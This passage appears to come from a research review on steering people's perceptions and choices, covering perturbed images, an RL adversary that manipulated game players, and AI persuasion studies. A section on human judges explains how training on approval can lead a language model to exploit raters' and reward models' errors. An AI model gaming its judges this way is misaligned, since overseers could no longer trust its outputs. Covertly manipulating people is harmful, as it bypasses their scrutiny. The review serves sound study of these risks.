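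As in the adversarial experiments, Cherep and colleagues optimised the pictures on machines and then tested whether the effect transferred to people. Their edits were very different, however, and they stress that these are not adversarial perturbations. The edits included better lighting and a tidier room, which are ordinary reasons to prefer a photograph. The results show that automated search can find the kind of effective presentation that photographers and advertisers already look for by hand.

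The study suggests how people could encounter machine-optimised images even if nobody intends to influence them. If shoppers let AI agents choose products, sellers have a reason to optimise their photographs for those agents, and human shoppers will see the same photographs. Cherep and colleagues tried to protect the agents by making the lighting, background and other surroundings of competing pictures more alike before the agents chose. This reduced the effect but did not remove it.

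A direct test of the missing step would make only small changes to the pixels. Researchers could train a guide model on people's ratings of faces, then make two versions of each photograph, one perturbed to look more trustworthy and the other to look older. Some participants would choose which version looks more trustworthy and others which looks older, so a general preference for sharper or stranger pictures could not produce the predicted result in both groups. Researchers could then ask participants to entrust money to the person in the picture. A similar experiment could test memorability by mixing perturbed and control photographs in a long series and checking which ones people recognise later.

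The inferior temporal cortex connects to the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, so Gaziv and colleagues suggest that image perturbations that control its neurons might also influence those areas. The perturbations could perhaps be delivered through augmented-reality glasses. The researchers call the idea speculative and have beneficial uses in mind.

### A network that learned to steer people's choices

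Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied the idea of adversarial attacks to human decisions by altering the sequence of events in simple games rather than the images.

Training a network directly on people would have taken too many trials, so they worked in two stages. First, they fitted a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one trial to the next, to records of people playing the game normally. This "learner model" predicted each person's next action. Its loss was

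$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi_t^n(a_t^n)$$

where $\pi_t^n(a_t^n)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\Theta$, gave to the action that person $n$ actually took on trial $t$. They then trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a reward. The adversary practised on the learner model and received a reward whenever the model behaved as the researchers wanted. Finally, new participants played against the trained adversary.

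In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary decided in advance which squares would pay on each trial. It tried to make people favour one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time.

The adversary did this by assigning the other square's rewards to trials when people were unlikely to choose it. Suppose someone chooses the other square on 30 of 100 trials. They would find seven or eight of its 25 rewards if the rewards were placed at random, but only two or three if every reward fell on a trial when they had a 10% chance of choosing that square. The adversary also rewarded the target several times in a row at the start, then saved the target's remaining rewards for when the person began to lose interest in it.

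The second game tested self-control. On each of 350 trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues admit that the increase may seem modest, but the adversary could change nothing else and received no information about how the current player was doing.

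The third game involved trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which returned between none and all of it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

The selfish adversary began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a player that made random repayments. The fair adversary also repaid generously at first, then returned amounts that evened out the earnings. For example, if someone invested 10 units and these became 30, it returned about a third, leaving each player with 20. It produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish adversary or the random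 player, so the same method can also be used for cooperative goals.

As with images, the effect depended on which model guided the adversary. The adversary trained on human data got its model of human players to choose the target square 76.4% of the time, but got Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, to choose it only 55.2% of the time. An adversary trained against Q-learning had similarly little success with the model of human players, which chose the target 58.1% of the time. Steering people therefore required information about how people in particular learn.

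The 20-point bias in the first game is ten times the 2-point bias from the smallest pixel perturbations, but the adversary had much more control. It determined what players experienced over many trials and, in the first and third games, adapted to each player. An app that selects each user's feedback has this kind of control, unlike an altered photograph. Players may have responded sensibly to the evidence they saw, since the adversary had hidden the rest. The stakes were also small, with a basic payment of 40 cents, so players had little reason to examine the pattern of rewards carefully.

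### How perturbations compare with open persuasion

People can also use AI to influence others through conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading language models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In conversations on British policy issues, the models shifted people's agreement about 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

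The models' advantage appears to come from how much information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, the number fell to about 12 and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

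Covert influence is closer than open persuasion to what a perturbation would do, and it had a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against a person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

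| Influence | What researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes of up to 2 levels | Choice of the more target-like of two pictures | 2 points above chance |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | Answer to a yes-or-no policy question | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | Answer to the same policy question | 21 points |
| Rewards placed by a trained adversary | Choice between two equally rewarded squares | 20 points above an even split |

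The table compares effects measured under different conditions, so it does not show that perturbations are twice as powerful as covert argument. The chatbot had to change opinions that people already held, whereas the perturbation influenced answers to a question that nobody cared about, with almost no other evidence to favor either answer. Even if a perturbation could target opinions, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would change very few answers when those opinions were firm.

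Perturbations would have a practical advantage over chatbots because they could travel in pictures that people already look at, and so need no extra attention. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments overstate the danger of chatbots because chatbots can't force users into a conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly considers attention harder to obtain than persuasiveness. A very weak influence that reaches many people could in principle matter more than a strong one that reaches few, but only if it affects people's decisions.

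Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny through deception. A successful perturbation would be manipulation, since a viewer can't examine or answer a pattern that looks like noise. Someone might therefore object to using perturbations on people even if they changed almost nothing.

### Use outside the laboratory and reasons for doubt

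Veerabadran and colleagues describe a potential risk but report no case of anyone using perturbations to influence the public. Such a case would be hard to spot, because viewers would notice nothing to report and an investigator would probably need the original photograph to find the change. A lack of reports would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

Documented attempts at visual influence have been far less subtle. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 vote. Sponsors spent more than $187 million promoting them. One showed a Texas candidate defacing a Bible, but he won. Voters did not respond in any obvious way to images designed to provoke them, although election results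 alone can't show how the candidate would have done without the advertisement.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds the same gap for conversation. AI persuades people very effectively in studies, but he sees no evidence of comparable effects outside them. If strong and open methods are so much less effective outside experiments, there is even less reason to expect a 2-point bias that appears only in a forced comparison to influence people in everyday life.

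Sceptics can also argue that the results depend on the choices experimenters offer. Dujmović and colleagues found that people agreed with a network's labels for fooling images much less often when the alternative labels also fitted the picture. Everyday decisions also rarely resemble a choice between two copies of one photograph. Someone scrolling past a perturbed image of a vase has no second copy to compare it with and nothing to prompt them to think of cats.

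An attacker could also use methods that have larger effects and don't need a guide model. For example, a seller can legally use a more flattering photograph, and a campaign can choose a picture in which its candidate smiles. Perturbations would mainly appeal to someone who needed to leave a picture's apparent content unchanged, for instance to get around a rule against misleading edits.

The sceptical case is strong for the perturbations tested so far, but the 2-point bias they produced isn't an upper limit. Those perturbations came from networks that nobody had trained to match human vision. Adversarially trained guide models were far more effective with larger changes, but nobody seems to have used one in a paired comparison with changes of 2 levels. That experiment would be inexpensive, and finding a bias of 5 or 10 points would make the concern more serious.

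### Human judges under optimisation

People's mistakes in judging AI systems are another safety concern. Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate or compare answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people mistakenly rate some answers too highly, this process can favour those answers.

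Suppose a judge's score for an answer is $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the answer's real quality and $e$ is the judge's error. If both vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, a random answer has an average error of zero. The best-scoring answer out of 1,000 has an expected score of about 4.6, half of which is error, so choosing answers by their scores favours those the judge overrates.

Rare mistakes make the problem worse. If one answer in 10,000 badly misleads the judge, a developer who checks 1,000 random answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. A search through 100,000 answers will almost certainly find several and may choose one of them as the best. Adversarial images show the same contrast between random noise and a directed search.

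Dezfouli and colleagues' work is a closer parallel to training a language model on a reward model than the image experiments are. They fitted one network, the learner model, to human behaviour and then trained a second, the adversary, against it. The adversary got its target choice 76.4% of the time from the learner model and 70% from real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed, but part of the gap could also reflect quirks of the model that people don't share. A language model could likewise exploit both the human judges' errors and errors that only the reward model makes. A better reward model would remove only its own errors, so the judges' errors would need a different remedy.

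Hackenburg and colleagues provide direct evidence that people can be poor judges of what an AI tells them. People were hardly more likely to suspect the AI of dishonesty when more of its claims were false ($r = 0.05$). False claims were also as strongly associated with a sense of having learned a lot as true claims were. Training a system to get high ratings from these people would therefore have done little to reward accuracy. However, the researchers had instructed the models to persuade, so the study does not show that training on approval alone leads models to make false claims.

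The comparison with pixel perturbations breaks down in several places:

- A perturbation has to stay within a small budget around an existing photograph. A language model can write anything, so its search covers many more possible ways to mislead.
- The pixel pattern contains nothing that a viewer can check. A judge can look up a claim, run a program or ask for a source.
- People saw the perturbed pictures without help. Developers can give judges more time, training and AI assistance.

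Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If an answer exploits a weakness they all share, the majority is wrong as often as each judge. Gaziv and colleagues' altered animal images led most viewers to the same wrong label, so a majority vote would have chosen that label.

Because of these differences, the image experiments provide little evidence of how often human judges fail. They show that a search on a model can find inputs that move people's answers in a chosen direction, which makes the concern plausible. Estimating the size of the risk requires experiments on the judges themselves, using answers that a model has optimised for their approval and facts that the researchers can verify.

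### What the research can contribute to safety

Elsayed and Mozer suggested measuring vision models' alignment with people by designing perturbations of equal size on several models and seeing which perturbations sway people most. "Alignment" here means that people and the model respond to images in similar ways, not that an AI system shares human goals, as the word often means in AI safety.

The measure works poorly with tiny perturbations. Convolutional and self-attention networks produced human target choices of 51.5% and 52.5%. To reliably detect a true difference of that size, researchers would need about

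$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

independent answers for each model. Larger perturbations separate models much more easily. At a length of 30, an adversarially trained guide model led people to the target about 60% of the time, while a standard network had almost no effect. A few dozen answers would reveal that difference.

A high score would still be incomplete evidence. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* recommends evaluating robustness and agreement with people separately, because robust classifiers confidently disagreed with people about images built to divide them. A safety evaluation could check both whether a model's perturbations affect people and whether people accept the model's answers on controversial images. The search for controversial images needs only a model's scores, not its weights, so outside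 auditors could run it on a commercial system if the company disclosed those scores. The study's 10,080 human judgements could also serve as a first test for new models.

Such tests matter most where a system has to see what a person would see. If a driver-assistance system and a human supervisor make different mistakes, the supervisor can catch the system's errors. A closer match between them would make the system's behaviour easier to predict, but the same altered road sign could then mislead both. A developer might therefore prefer a robust model to one that shares every human weakness.

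Behavioural experiments also test researchers' intuition. Veerabadran and colleagues caution their field against relying on intuition and self-reflection alone, which had led many researchers to assume that perturbations did not affect people. Intuition can also exaggerate a danger. Velez and colleagues found that one open conversation had a far larger effect than weeks of covert argument from a chatbot, even though the covert argument sounds more alarming.

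The same methods can also help people. L-WISE strengthened the features that distinguish kinds of moth and skin lesion, which helped beginners learn to recognise them, and Dezfouli and colleagues' fair adversary evened out players' earnings. Both influence people through patterns that a computer found and the participants may not have noticed. An experimenter can tell volunteers about this beforehand and explain it afterwards. A company that used the methods on its customers would have to decide what to disclose, and regulators could ask for the kind of controlled comparison that revealed the effects.
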